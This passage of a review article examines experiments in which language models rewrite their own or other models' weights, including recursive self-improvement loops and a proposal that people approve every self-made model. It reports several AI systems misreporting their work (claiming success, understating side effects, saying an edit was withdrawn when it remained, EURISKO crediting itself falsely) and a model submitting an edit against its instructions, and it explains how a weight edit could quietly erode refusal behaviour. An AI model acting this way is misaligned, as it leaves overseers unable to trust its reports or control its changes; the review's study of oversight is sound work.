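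Fan and colleagues stored the damaged matrix in the same 16-bit format as the rest of the 27B model, so the model could not use the format to find the fault. It had to use the size of the weights.

### Whether the model saw the original weights

A model that could read the undamaged weights could easily repair the damaged copy by comparing the two versions and copying the right values back. A model can't read its own weights just by producing text, so running on the undamaged weights doesn't give it that access. But the base model's files and the record of the damage were on the same machine, and the first protocol did not block access to them.

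Of the 573 code runs that Fan and colleagues checked, 233 came from the four repair sessions, one for each model size. None of the 233 touched an environment variable, a framework module or a file outside the session's own folder. The function for loading "original" weights returned the damaged copy. In a different session, the 2B model's code imported a framework module and created an empty folder, but it didn't open any weights.

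The researchers audited their own experiment, so it would be better if someone else repeated the audit. The model's mistake in the repair is also fairly good evidence for their conclusion that it was working without the original weights. With those weights, it could have restored the eight rows exactly and identified the other 19 matrices as undamaged.

### Engineered repairs and a fresh copy

Engineers already have methods for dealing with corrupted weights. These methods usually address bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Flipping a single bit can make a weight enormous if it is the wrong bit. Radiation and failing hardware can cause bit flips, and attackers can cause them deliberately.

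To prepare for such faults, *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed test input through the undamaged model and stores the results. If a later run gives a different result, it compares the new outputs with the stored ones layer by layer, then narrows the fault down to rows and columns. It solves a set of linear equations to recover the exact original weights. This is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model, but the stored data covers at most 50 corrupted weights per layer, and the Illinois damage affected 139,264 in one layer.

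Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, describe a method that needs no preparation and no clean copy. It multiplies what each layer adds to the hidden state by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha\, F_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state before layer $i$, and $F_i(h_i)$ is what the layer adds. The program tries values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4 for one layer at a time and measures the model's error. The error changes little for a healthy layer, but for a corrupted one it rises sharply when $\alpha$ increases and falls when $\alpha$ decreases. The program then sets $\alpha$ to zero for the corrupted layer, which removes its contribution.

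| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LM-Fix | Data stored while the model was healthy | Original values, for up to 50 weights per layer |
| BitFlipScope without a clean copy | The corrupted model and test questions | From 3.2% to 51%, against 61% before the fault |
| BitFlipScope with a clean copy | Clean weights for comparison | Full accuracy |
| Repair by the 27B model | An undamaged model as editor, and practice problems | From 0% to 33.0%, against 58.5% before the fault |
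| Reloading | A clean copy of all the weights | Full accuracy |

The BitFlipScope figures without a clean copy are for Llama 3.2 3B on multiple-choice questions after a bit flip, so they don't prove that the method is better than the 27B model's repair, but they make it an obvious baseline. The noise in layer 30 should produce a signal similar to that of a bit flip, and running the procedure on the Illinois copy would have taken little compute.

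Fan and colleagues reply that engineers design each of these methods for one kind of fault, whereas their model had no such procedure. This is an advantage if it holds up. The model devised its own search and changed course when its tests went badly, and the same approach could in principle handle a fault nobody had planned for. But so far the evidence is one session on one fault, in a task that already identified corrupted values as the problem. Fan and colleagues suggest varying the place, kind and strength of the damage, which would test how general the skill is.

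The editor in this experiment is the undamaged base model, so anyone who can run it already has the clean weights. Copying them over would restore all of the lost accuracy without a two-and-a-half-hour session. Karamat and colleagues point out that reloading isn't always easy, since moving a large model takes time, some devices keep no second copy, and stored copies can be corrupt too. In those cases, the repair would need a different model as the editor, or damage mild enough for the model to repair itself.

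## What happened with the smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the 2B, 4B and 9B models the same two tasks as the 27B model, and none of them improved itself or repaired its damaged copy. They conclude in the abstract that the ability to rewrite one's own weights "emerges with scale". There is good evidence that the 27B model worked differently from the others, but much less evidence about which sizes can succeed.

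### Three sessions without a gain

At the start, models of all four sizes ran out of tokens on many answers but got at least 95% of the finished ones right. The smaller models ran out on more answers than the 27B model, so a good edit could have helped them more. The table compares their sessions with the 27B model's first session, which had the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Tensors are the named tables and vectors that hold a model's weights.

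| Model | Ran out of tokens at the start | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Reads of hidden states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 86.7% | 90% | 0 | 0 | No edit |
| 4B | 48.4% | 12% | 17 | 0 | Withdrew an edit of 240 tensors |
| 9B | 45.3% | 37% | 18 | 1 | Submitted an edit of 23 tensors |
| 27B | 35.2% | 25% | 5 | 2 | Withdrew an edit of 10 tensors |

The 2B model had changed none of its weights after 160 turns. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it never requested a run of its own weights on a problem. It described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit, which contradicted the opening message.

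The 4B model wrote working code and correctly identified the token limit as its problem. It named its linear-attention layers as a possible cause, the same type the 27B model changed in its best edit. But it never read its hidden states, and its edits were guesses, such as cutting the query heads in those layers from 16 to 8. In each of its 17 paired tests, the unedited model solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none.

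After the first of these tests, the 4B model wrote that its random changes were harmful, yet it kept adding new ones until the edit covered 240 tensors. With the earlier damage still in place, even a good change could not have shown a benefit. The obvious remedy was to start again from the unedited weights, but the model withdrew its edits only at the end of the session, with one run left.

The 9B model came closer to the 27B model's method. It read its hidden states and found that looping and normal answers differed most in the last layers. The 27B model turned a difference like this into a direction and edited along it, but the 9B model added random noise to attention weights in those layers. It described the change as small. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and the weights in the model's MLP output matrices have a standard deviation of at most about 0.012. If its attention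 weights are similar, the noise was nearly as large as the weights.

The 9B model also tested its edits only on a few problems that it already failed. In the notation of the paired test, $g^0_{ij}$ is then 0 for every answer, which leaves

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g^1_{ij} \ge 0$$

The measured change can't be negative, so an edit that does nothing and an edit that ruins the model both score zero. There were other warning signs, such as a test in which every answer from the edited model ended in a loop. The model concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them anyway, against its instructions. On 200 held-out problems, its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer was garbled text that ran to the token limit.

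### Three failed repairs

Fan and colleagues damaged the smaller models in the same way as the 27B model, by adding noise to eight rows of one matrix about halfway through the network. Every damaged copy scored 0% before and after its session. The 2B model never read a weight, because 99% of its code runs failed.

The 4B model calculated statistics that were too large for the number format it was using. It mistook this overflow for a fault in the hidden states and attributed it to layer 21, the first layer its code had printed, although the damage was in layer 15. The model then added noise to many layers, later replaced that with much weaker noise, and submitted the result after nine tests in a row had shown no difference from the damaged copy.

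The 9B model printed the evidence it needed to find the damage, but its output didn't mention it. Its code printed the standard deviation of every MLP output matrix while adding noise to each in a loop. The standard deviation was 0.0985 for the damaged matrix and at most 0.0124 for the others. The 27B model had found its own damaged matrix from a similar outlier. The 9B model kept trying changes elsewhere, solved nothing in 17 tests, and submitted an edit to the decay rates of six layers between 24 and 30, although its damage was also in layer 15.

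### The six-step score

Fan and colleagues score each session from 0 to 6, with one point for each step that they think self-rewriting requires.

| Step | Condition for the point | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write working code | Fewer than half of the code runs fail | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run itself | At least one run of the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test its edits | At least one paired test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
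| Read its hidden states | At least one read | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Act on its tests | The final decision fits the test results | No | No | No | Yes |
| Improve itself | A significant gain on held-out problems | No | No | No | Second session only |
| Total | | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5, then 6 |

In the repair sessions, the scores were 0, 3, 3 and 6. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". That is convincing here, because the 4B and 9B models could change their weights but couldn't design a useful test or draw the right conclusion from a bad result.

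The score makes the progression look more orderly than it was. A model earns a point for reading the hidden states once, even if it learns nothing from them. That point puts the 9B model ahead of the 4B model, although the 9B model submitted a ruinous edit and the 4B model withdrew and kept its original weights. The 4B model arguably deserves the point for the fifth step, because its final decision fit its tests. That would tie the two models.

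Not every step seems necessary. When the 27B model repaired its damaged copy, the hidden states led it to the wrong layers, and it found the damage by examining the weights instead.

### How much one session can prove

Fan and colleagues report one complete session for each smaller model and task. The 27B model had twelve complete sessions on its own weights, including two under an earlier version of the second protocol. Of the eight sessions under the final version, two produced a significant gain. If a smaller model had the same 25% chance, a single session would miss its ability three times in four. The chance that all three smaller models would fail is then

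$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

Three failures are therefore unsurprising even if size makes no difference. The 25% rate is also very uncertain, since two successes in eight sessions are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 65%. Ruling out a 25% rate for a smaller model at the usual 95% level would take 11 failures in a row. At three and a half hours per session, that is about 39 hours per model, which seems reasonable for such a prominent claim.

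The repair is a somewhat better test, because a successful edit certainly exists and all four sizes worked under the same rules. But each size again had only one session. If all four models had been equally likely to succeed, a single success would still have come from the largest a quarter of the time.

The models worked on their own weights under different conditions. All the 27B model's gains came from sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the two largest came from sessions that also had a final check on reserved problems. The smaller models had no sessions with either feature. At the shared limit of 16,384 tokens, no model improved itself, and the 27B model withdrew, as the 4B model did.

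The token limit probably matters less than the final check. Even at the full limit, the 4B model had time for 19 of its 20 runs and the 9B model had time for all 20, but both used them badly. The final check might have prevented the 9B model's worst mistake, because it would have tested the edit on problems that the unedited model could solve, and a collapse to zero would have been obvious.

The way the smaller models failed suggests that they lacked the 27B model's ability and weren't just unlucky. In its unsuccessful sessions, the 27B model tested its edits and withdrew when the results were poor. It never submitted an edit that lowered held-out accuracy in its twelve sessions on its own weights. The 2B model, however, couldn't write working code in either task, and the 4B and 9B models both submitted repairs that had solved nothing in any test.

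Fan and colleagues stopped a second 9B session after 55 turns because the model was editing its weights much as the 4B model had. By then it had used ten runs and never read its hidden states. They should have let the session finish, since stopping one that looks hopeless removes any chance of a late success. Although incomplete, the session suggests that the 9B model's complete session was not a fluke.

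The difference in behaviour is therefore probably real, but it may not be specific to self-rewriting. A model whose Python fails nine times in ten would presumably fail at most long programming tasks. Four sizes from one family also can't establish that the ability appears at a certain size, which is what "emerges" suggests. The score rises fairly steadily from 0 to 6, and only its last two steps separate the 27B model from the rest.

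### Evidence from other models

A much smaller model has improved itself with more help from the surrounding framework. In *Self-WSP*, Qwen3.5-0.8B picks one or two tensors from a list, sees some of their values and statistics, and specifies the change by filling in a fixed form, so it doesn't have to write a working program. The framework tests each edit on two batches of practice problems and keeps it only if the total number of correct answers rises enough and the score doesn't fall on either batch.

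In the best of 24 runs from the original weights on each benchmark, the 0.8B model's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 24.7% on MATH-500. In the six runs per benchmark that the researchers had chosen beforehand, accuracy still rose by an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500.

The model showed little understanding of what it was doing. When the list followed the order of the layers, 62% of its valid edits went to the first layer. In the edit behind the 61.0%, it multiplied one tensor by −1.979 and described this as removing a scaling by that number, when it was adding one. Another explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." When the list was in random order, a program that made random edits under the same rules did as well as the model on GSM8K, scoring 32.8% against the model's 31.9%, but did worse on MATH-500.

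The 0.8B model succeeded once a program ran the tests and made the decisions, which fits the explanation that small models lack the skill to experiment on themselves. It also means that self-improvement in general doesn't require a large model. The 0.8B model's best edits changed the same property as the 27B model's best edit, the speed at which linear-attention layers forget. But the 0.8B model was an easy case, since almost any edit that stopped its reasoning loops would help.

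In WeightBench, Marasini and colleagues provide evidence on scale from another model family. They compared three Claude 5.5 models, which they order by size. These models edited other networks rather than themselves.

| Group of tasks | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a network does | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 |
| Repairing a network | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
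| Writing a network from scratch | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 |
| Average | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.535 |

The average score rises with model size, which supports the general idea. Most of the increase comes from the network-writing tasks, while scores on the repair tasks, the group closest to the Illinois tasks, improve only gradually. Opus's score may be too low, because 11 of its runs are still awaiting review, compared with one of Sonnet's. Even so, no ability seems to be absent at one size and present at the next.

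Size is a poor guide to how well models from different families edit. Skianis and Likas repeated their word and number tasks with two open-weight editors. On new items, edits by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 73.9% and those by GLM-5.2 averaged 5.2%, while three leading proprietary models reached between 86.1% and 91.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the 27B model, yet only one of its six edits was accurate, harmless and within the rules.

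Some of these failures resemble those of the small Qwen models. After GLM-5.2's edit for opposites, the edited model correctly answered 93.8% of the examples it had seen but only 2.6% of new ones, and GLM-5.2 reported success. After DeepSeek's edit for capital cities, the edited model got every test item right, but its perplexity rose above 10³⁵. DeepSeek described the side effects as limited in its final report. Skianis and Likas made only one run per task, and a cost cap ended two of the twelve runs.

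The same DeepSeek model did better in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), where, as an agent, it edited and pruned a small language model and set up controls to separate the causes of each improvement. One small edit brought the small model's notation for differential equations closer to the reference style without changing how many it solved. Standard procedures did as well when given the location or settings the agent had found. An editor's success evidently depends a lot on the task and the tools.

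How much an edit helps also depends on the model being edited. Hu and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-9B for seven sets of tasks, it kept the original weights for four. For the other three, its edits gained between 1.5 and 3.0 points, compared with around 30 for its best edits of the 0.8B model. In the Illinois experiment, the editor and the edited model are always the same size, so the results can't show which of the two matters more.

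The 27B and 9B models could each try to repair the other's damaged copy. This would help separate the editor's skill from the difficulty of the repair. If the 27B model could repair both copies and the 9B model neither, over several sessions each, that would be much stronger evidence that the larger model is the better editor.

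## A later experiment in which the edited model edits again

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. Zhang and Li trace the idea to I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined machines that improve their own means of self-improvement. The process would matter most if the improvements compounded, with each one making the system better at finding the next.

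Some notation helps to separate these ideas. Let $G(e, m)$ be the average gain when model $e$ edits model $m$, and let $M_0$ be the base model. Every Illinois session started from the published weights, so all of them measure $G(M_0, M_0)$. Fan and colleagues call the series "a first step toward the loop", which is fair, but no edited model ever worked as an editor. In a loop, $M_0$ edits itself to become $M_1$, then $M_1$ edits itself to become $M_2$, and so on. The gains compound only if editing also improves the editor:

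$$G(M_1, M_1) > G(M_0, M_1)$$

In words, the edited model must do better on its own weights than the original model would do on those same weights.

Zhang and Li ran such a loop later in November 2026. In their system, SELFWRITE, each accepted edit becomes part of the weights, and the edited model writes the next edit. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size as the one in the Illinois experiment. After five rounds, which they call generations, its accuracy on a separate set of 500 maths problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%.

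### One generation of SELFWRITE

The problems come from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection. After removing duplicates and problems that overlap with well-known tests, Zhang and Li had 14,738 left. They set aside 500 selection problems, which decide whether an edit is accepted, and 500 test problems, which only measure the result. Each generation then has four steps:

1. The current model answers 500 freshly drawn problems, four times each, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.
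2. The same model works in eight independent sessions. In each one it studies its answers and its weights, then writes a program that builds one edit.
3. The framework scores each edit on the 500 selection problems, again with four answers per problem, and compares it with the current model.
4. The framework merges the edit with the largest gain into the weights. If no edit has a positive gain, the current model stays as it is.

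In a session, the model can read its full reasoning and compare its hidden states on right and wrong answers. To test an edit, it can only check whether the edit makes the correct answers to some practice problems more probable. It can't run an edited version of itself on problems and count the correct answers, as the 27B model in Illinois did constantly. The eight sessions also share only ten minutes of GPU time for exploration. Each session therefore produces something close to an informed guess, which is properly tested only afterwards, outside the model's control.

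That arrangement avoids two weaknesses of the Illinois sessions. The editor can't be misled by choosing a bad test, as the 9B model was. The token limit also stays the same from selection to the final test, instead of rising fourfold.

SELFWRITE also restricts the size of an edit. Each change to a matrix $W$ must be a product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, within two caps:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(BA) \le 64, \qquad \frac{\lVert BA\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert} \le 0.1$$

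The rank is the number of independent directions in which the change can write. Weakening a single direction has rank one, so an edit could weaken up to 64 directions in each matrix. The second cap limits the norm of the change to 10% of the matrix's norm. The layer-8 edit in Illinois, which changed its matrices by 0.6% and 0.1%, would easily have passed. The edit behind the 6.6-point gain doesn't fit the format, because the time-step bias isn't one of the matrices SELFWRITE can change.

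The caps apply to each generation separately, so they limit the total change only loosely. Five maximum-size edits in the same direction could change a matrix by $1.1^5 - 1$, or 61%.

### Four accepted edits

The base model got 73.95% of its answers to the selection problems right. With 500 problems and four answers each, one answer changes the score by 0.05 percentage points.

| Generation | Gain on the selection problems (points) | Net extra correct answers, of 2,000 | Accuracy afterwards |
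|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.20 | 24 | 75.15% |
| 2 | +0.50 | 10 | 75.65% |
| 3 | +0.10 | 2 | 75.75% |
| 4 | +0.70 | 14 | 76.45% |
| 5 | No edit accepted | 0 | 76.45% |

These gains are small compared with the noise. Suppose two versions of the model differ on whether an answer is right in 10% of cases. (For the layer-8 edit in Illinois, it was about 14%.) The standard error of the measured gain is then roughly

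$$\sqrt{0.10/2000} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 points. The third edit's gain of two answers is a small fraction of that, so the edit may just as well have done slight harm. Even the first edit's gain is less than two standard errors.

Picking the best of eight edits also inflates the selection scores, as picking the best of several did for the layer-8 edit. If the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.7 points, each version's own score has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The highest of eight errors averages 1.4 times that, or about 0.7 points, so the best of eight edits would look about 0.7 points better than the current model even if none of them did anything. Over five generations there were up to 40 edits, and the highest of 40 errors averages about 1.1 points.

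Luck in selection could therefore explain about 1.1 of the 2.50 points gained on the selection problems. That would leave 1.4, close to the 1.45 points gained on the test problems. The match is this close partly by coincidence, because the 10% is a guess, but luck in selection should produce a gap of about this size between the two gains.

The test score is the better measure because it was not used to choose the edits. It rose by 29 correct answers out of 2,000, or 1.45 points. Zhang and Li give no interval for this gain, but with the same rough standard error of 0.7 points, a 95% interval would run from about zero to 2.9 points. The final model is therefore probably a little better than the base model, but the evidence is only about as strong as it was for the layer-8 edit, and far weaker than for the 6.6-point gain.

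Zhang and Li also report that the share of test problems solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 82.60% to 84.80%, a net gain of 11 problems. They take this to mean that the edited model solves problems the original missed in all four attempts. It no doubt does, but the original would also solve some of those problems if it had four new attempts.

It isn't clear what the edits did. Zhang and Li print an example program but don't describe the four edits that SELFWRITE accepted. They also don't report how many answers ran out of tokens before and after the edits, so the gain could come mostly from finishing more answers, as in Illinois, or from better maths.

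### Whether the gains compounded

The published results leave open the possibility that only the first edit helped. Zhang and Li measured test accuracy after every generation but published only the first and last scores. If the model had already reached 77.75% after its first edit, the other three produced no further net gain. The three missing scores would show whether the test gain built up gradually, though differences of a few answers would still be hard to interpret.

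Even if the improvement did build up gradually, that would only show that the gains accumulated. For them to compound, the model would also have to get better at editing. Zhang and Li write that "the editor improves together with the model it edits", but they only measured how well the model solves maths problems. A model that is a point or two better at maths may be no better at writing programs that edit weights.

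The obvious test is to let the unedited model keep editing and compare $G(M_0, M_1)$ with $G(M_1, M_1)$. Zhang and Li report no such run. The later editors could also see the best programs from earlier generations and the selection result of every earlier edit, so a fair test would give the unedited model the same information. With it, the unedited model might have done equally well.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random edits. The framework could generate eight random edits per generation within the same caps and keep the best one by the same rule. In *Self-WSP*, random edits did as well as the model's own on one of two maths benchmarks, so they might do as well here. If random edits also gained about 1.45 points on the test problems, the improvement would be due to the selection step.

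SELFWRITE establishes only that a 27B model can edit itself, take on the edited weights, and go on producing working edits for several generations without its maths performance collapsing. That wasn't guaranteed, since an edit could have damaged the model and made its later edits progressively worse. The first gain was the largest and the fifth generation found none, so there is no sign of acceleration.

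### Loops that use training or rewrite code

Three other systems from September and October 2026 also feed an improved version into the next round. They use gradient training, changes to the code around a model, or both. Their authors did test whether the improved system was better at making further improvements, with mixed results.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two cycles of a method called MASS on Qwen3.6-27B. The model first writes a plan that divides a research task among several copies of itself. It carries out the plan, judges the result and revises the plan. It then uses its best plan to attempt each task 18 times, ranks the attempts, and is fine-tuned on the top ones. The second cycle starts from the weights the first produced.

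Two stronger models from other companies compared the results on three test tasks. They chose the first-cycle model's work over the base model's in 53.9% of judgments, and the second-cycle model's over the base model's in 69.9%. The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model in 60.8% of judgments, so the second cycle seems to have helped more than the first. This pattern is consistent with compounding gains, but three tasks are too few to establish them.

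To test the improver separately, Lee and colleagues had the base model carry out plans written by the first-cycle model and plans it had written itself. The judges preferred the results of the first-cycle model's plans 64% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that training had made the model a better planner, although eight of the twelve tasks were ones it had trained on.

Some of the improvement came from the model finishing more work, much as in Illinois. On MLR-Bench, where the model has to produce a research paper, its average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 over the two cycles. It delivered 50 of 60 papers, up from 31, while the average score of a delivered paper fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88.

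In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of improvers. Their system improves a model by creating training data, fine-tuning the model, and rewriting the prompts and tools around it. Written instructions guide these choices, and the model also revises the instructions after each round. Fine-tuning always starts from the same base weights so that errors don't build up across training runs.

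After the first round, Tan and colleagues ran two branches from the same improved system with the same budget, one using the original instructions and the other using the revised ones. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 4.9 points with the original instructions and by 7.2 with the revised ones. SELFWRITE lacks this comparison, which showed that the improver did get better here. The difference came from the revised instructions, however, so it provides little evidence about whether editing a model's weights makes it a better editor.

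The gains still shrank. With revised instructions, the system gained 7.2 points in the second round but only 1.4 in the fifth. Without them, the gain fell from 4.9 to 0.7. Over five rounds, the system gained 26.2 points with revised instructions and 20.7 without. Tan and colleagues say the gains shrank because such a loop mostly makes better use of abilities the model already has. A system that keeps getting better at improving itself can still make smaller gains if the easy improvements run out faster than its skill grows.

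In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's code but not the language model's weights. The code controls how the model searches for solutions and what it remembers. In eight days, their system AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's average score on research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

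In that run, the engineers' agent made every edit to the improved agent, so the main run doesn't meet the definition at the start of this section, despite the paper's title. Srikanth and colleagues separately had an agent from the middle of the run rewrite its own code, and compared it with the engineers' agent doing the same job, with three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a definitive test would cost too much.

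| System | What changes | Result with the improved improver | Result with the original improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS | Weights, through gradient training | Preferred in 64% of judgments | Preferred in 36% |
| MetaRSI | Training data, weights, and the prompts and tools around the model | +7.2 points | +4.9 points |
| AIDE² | The agent's code | Final score of 0.780 | Final score of 0.782 |
| SELFWRITE | Weights, through code the model writes | +0.50 points in generation 2 | Not tested |

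The AIDE² experiments also point to a weakness in SELFWRITE's acceptance rule. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky score can throw off every later search, because each search starts from the last accepted version. SELFWRITE accepts any positive gain, so an edit that raised the score by two answers became the basis for the fourth generation. Requiring a minimum gain, or testing the winner again on fresh problems, would make SELFWRITE less likely to accept an edit because of a lucky score.

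### When repeated self-training makes a model worse

A self-training loop can also make a model worse. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had four small coding models write programs, trained each model on its own output, and repeated this for five rounds. They compared training with no review, with a fixed external check such as whether the code compiles, and with the model picking the programs it rated best.

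Every model scored lower at the end than at the start under every kind of review. The table shows accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, for the better-performing version of each kind of review.

| Model | At the start | No review | External check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
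| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external checks. Their reason is that self-review can turn into a rubber stamp. If a model writes program $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and accepts it with probability $r(c)$, the share of that program in the next training set is

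$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}$$

If the model comes to accept all its outputs at the same rate, $r$ cancels out and $q(c) = p(c)$. The model then trains on its own unfiltered output, including its mistakes. In the clearest case, the model rated its own code higher while the code got worse.

The argument is sound, but the table only partly supports the conclusion, because self-review did better than the external checks for three of the four models. The external checks were weak, since they tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, but not whether it solved the problem.

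These results don't mean that SELFWRITE will collapse. Song and colleagues replaced the model after every round whether or not it had improved, while SELFWRITE compares each edit with the current model on problems that have known answers. Zhang and Li cite the degradation as a reason for using selection problems that the editor can't read.

That safeguard weakens with use because the framework uses the same 500 problems to select edits in every generation. The more edits it tests on them, the more likely it is to accept one that happens to suit those particular problems. Drawing new selection problems for each generation would fix this, and the collection has more than enough.

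The selection problems are also all maths problems, so an edit that slightly improves maths but damages another skill would pass. In MASS, accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, fell from 62.6% to 61.1% over two cycles. The drop may be noise, but losses of that size would add up over many generations. Zhang and Li report no results outside maths for the final model.

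## The request that a person approve every self-made model

In the last sentence of their conclusion, Fan and colleagues ask people to evaluate every self-made model for safety as well as task performance, and ask that a person confirm each one before anyone uses it. The request does not appear in either version of the abstract. Neither SELFWRITE's developers nor the Illinois researchers report testing whether an edit made a model less safe.

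### Approval and constant change

Just before the request that a person approve every self-made model, Fan and colleagues describe a future in which getting that approval each time would be hard. In that future, anyone who can tell a model what it gets wrong could have it fix itself in one conversation. Deployed models could keep improving wherever they fail, and a robot could rewrite itself between tasks, much as sleep consolidates what a person learned during the day.

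If a robot rewrote its own model every night, someone would have to approve 365 new models a year. A company with 1,000 robots, each learning from its own mistakes, would need 1,000 approvals a day. At half an hour each, the reviews would be full-time work for more than 60 people. The company could review one edit and send it to every robot, but then the robots would no longer each learn from their own mistakes.

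Fan and colleagues also don't say who should approve each model. A user who complained about a fault will probably approve any edit that makes it go away. A trained reviewer would do better, but then a conversation alone would no longer be enough to improve a model.

In experiments like the current ones, approval would take little of a person's time. The 27B model submitted three edits in the eight sessions with a final check, so a person would have had three decisions to make. In SELFWRITE, edits are accepted automatically based on a score, and the edited model then works on the next edit. That already counts as using the model, so a person would have had to decide after every accepted edit, which happened four times in the whole run.

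In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in that phrase is. The answer matters because the request covers only models that a model makes of itself. Read literally, it excludes GPT-6 Astra's repair of the small Qwen model and would exclude two models that edit each other. There are good reasons to be stricter with self-made models than with ones that people edit. New versions could appear faster than people can examine them, and the same system produces both the edit and much of the evidence for it. But both reasons apply equally when a model edits a different model, so a rule for every edit that a model writes would make more sense.

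### What an approver could check

Reviewers would have an unusually clear record of each change. Fan and colleagues point out that each one is code that names the weights it alters, so people can read it, compare it and undo it "like a commit", a saved change in a programmer's version history. The edit behind the 6.6-point gain can be described in one short sentence.

Goedecke's criticism of the MIT work is that a smart human researcher could have done the same. That is good news for reviewers, because researchers can judge a model's weight edits if the model uses methods they already know.

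A reviewer could start by comparing every table of weights with the published version. Any difference the code doesn't explain is a warning. This check would have caught the edit that stayed on disk after the 27B model's first session, although the model had reported that the edit was withdrawn. An approval should therefore apply to one exact file, identified by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

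The next step would be to test the parts of an edit separately. Fan and colleagues did this with the repaired copy, but only after the session. The repair is the paper's best example of what a person's check can add, because a reviewer who tested the parts before approving it would have removed the 19 unnecessary changes and made the copy far more accurate.

A reviewer who looked even briefly would have stopped the edit that ruined the 9B model, because the model's own conclusion was that its changes didn't help. Other bad edits will come with more convincing justifications, so reviewers, rather than the model, should choose the tests.

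*递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an overview of recursive self-improvement on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), makes a broader case for human approval. It recommends that people keep a final veto, hide the evaluation from the system and put the evaluator beyond its control. One example is EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to credit itself falsely in the records of who had made each discovery. According to the overview, people's work will move from carrying out improvements to designing the tests and limits around them.

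A person reviewing a system like SELFWRITE could read the four accepted programs carefully, but would need software to screen the rest. Eight sessions in each of five generations could produce 40 programs and, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per session, 1,200 rounds.

Zhang and Li use several safeguards. The editor's code runs in a closed environment without network access, and the model's own judgment plays no part in accepting an edit. They also store every accepted edit so that a person can audit or reverse it, but nobody has to do so before the next generation begins.

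Reversing an edit is also harder in a loop. Deleting an Illinois edit restores the base model, but SELFWRITE's later edits build on the earlier ones. If a reviewer discovered after the fourth generation that the first edit was faulty, removing only that edit would leave a combination that nobody had tested. Going back to the model before the fault would be safer, but would also discard the later edits.

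SELFWRITE also rounds the weights after each merge:

$$W_{g+1} = \mathrm{round}(W_g + BA)$$

Subtracting $BA$ from the result may not give exactly $W_g$, so anyone who wants the old model back needs a saved copy of it. Restoring the weights also doesn't undo anything the faulty model did while in use, such as sending an email.

### Why readable code can hide a change in behaviour

The code shows which weights changed and by how much. The effect on an answer also depends on what the rest of the network computes from the prompt, which nobody can determine by reading the code.

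Session 2's edit is a good example. Its formula, $W' = W - 5\,uu^{\top}W$, is short, but $u$ is a list of thousands of numbers that the model measured from its hidden states. Suppose the same block sometimes adds another direction $v$, also of length one, that helps the model decline dangerous requests. With an edit of strength $\alpha$, the block adds $v - \alpha(u \cdot v)\,u$ instead, and the part of that along $v$ is

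$$1 - \alpha\,(u \cdot v)^2$$

The product $u \cdot v$ measures how much the two directions overlap. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

| Overlap of $u$ and $v$ | Left of $v$ at strength 0.05, as in the layer-8 edit | Left of $v$ at strength 5, as in session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 99.6% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 98.2% | −80% |

With an overlap of 0.6, session 2's edit would reverse the signal that helps the model refuse. Such a large overlap is unlikely by chance, because two random directions, each a list of thousands of numbers, typically overlap by only 0.01 or 0.02. But $u$ separates long, unfinished answers from finished ones, so it isn't random and might share something with caution or doubt.

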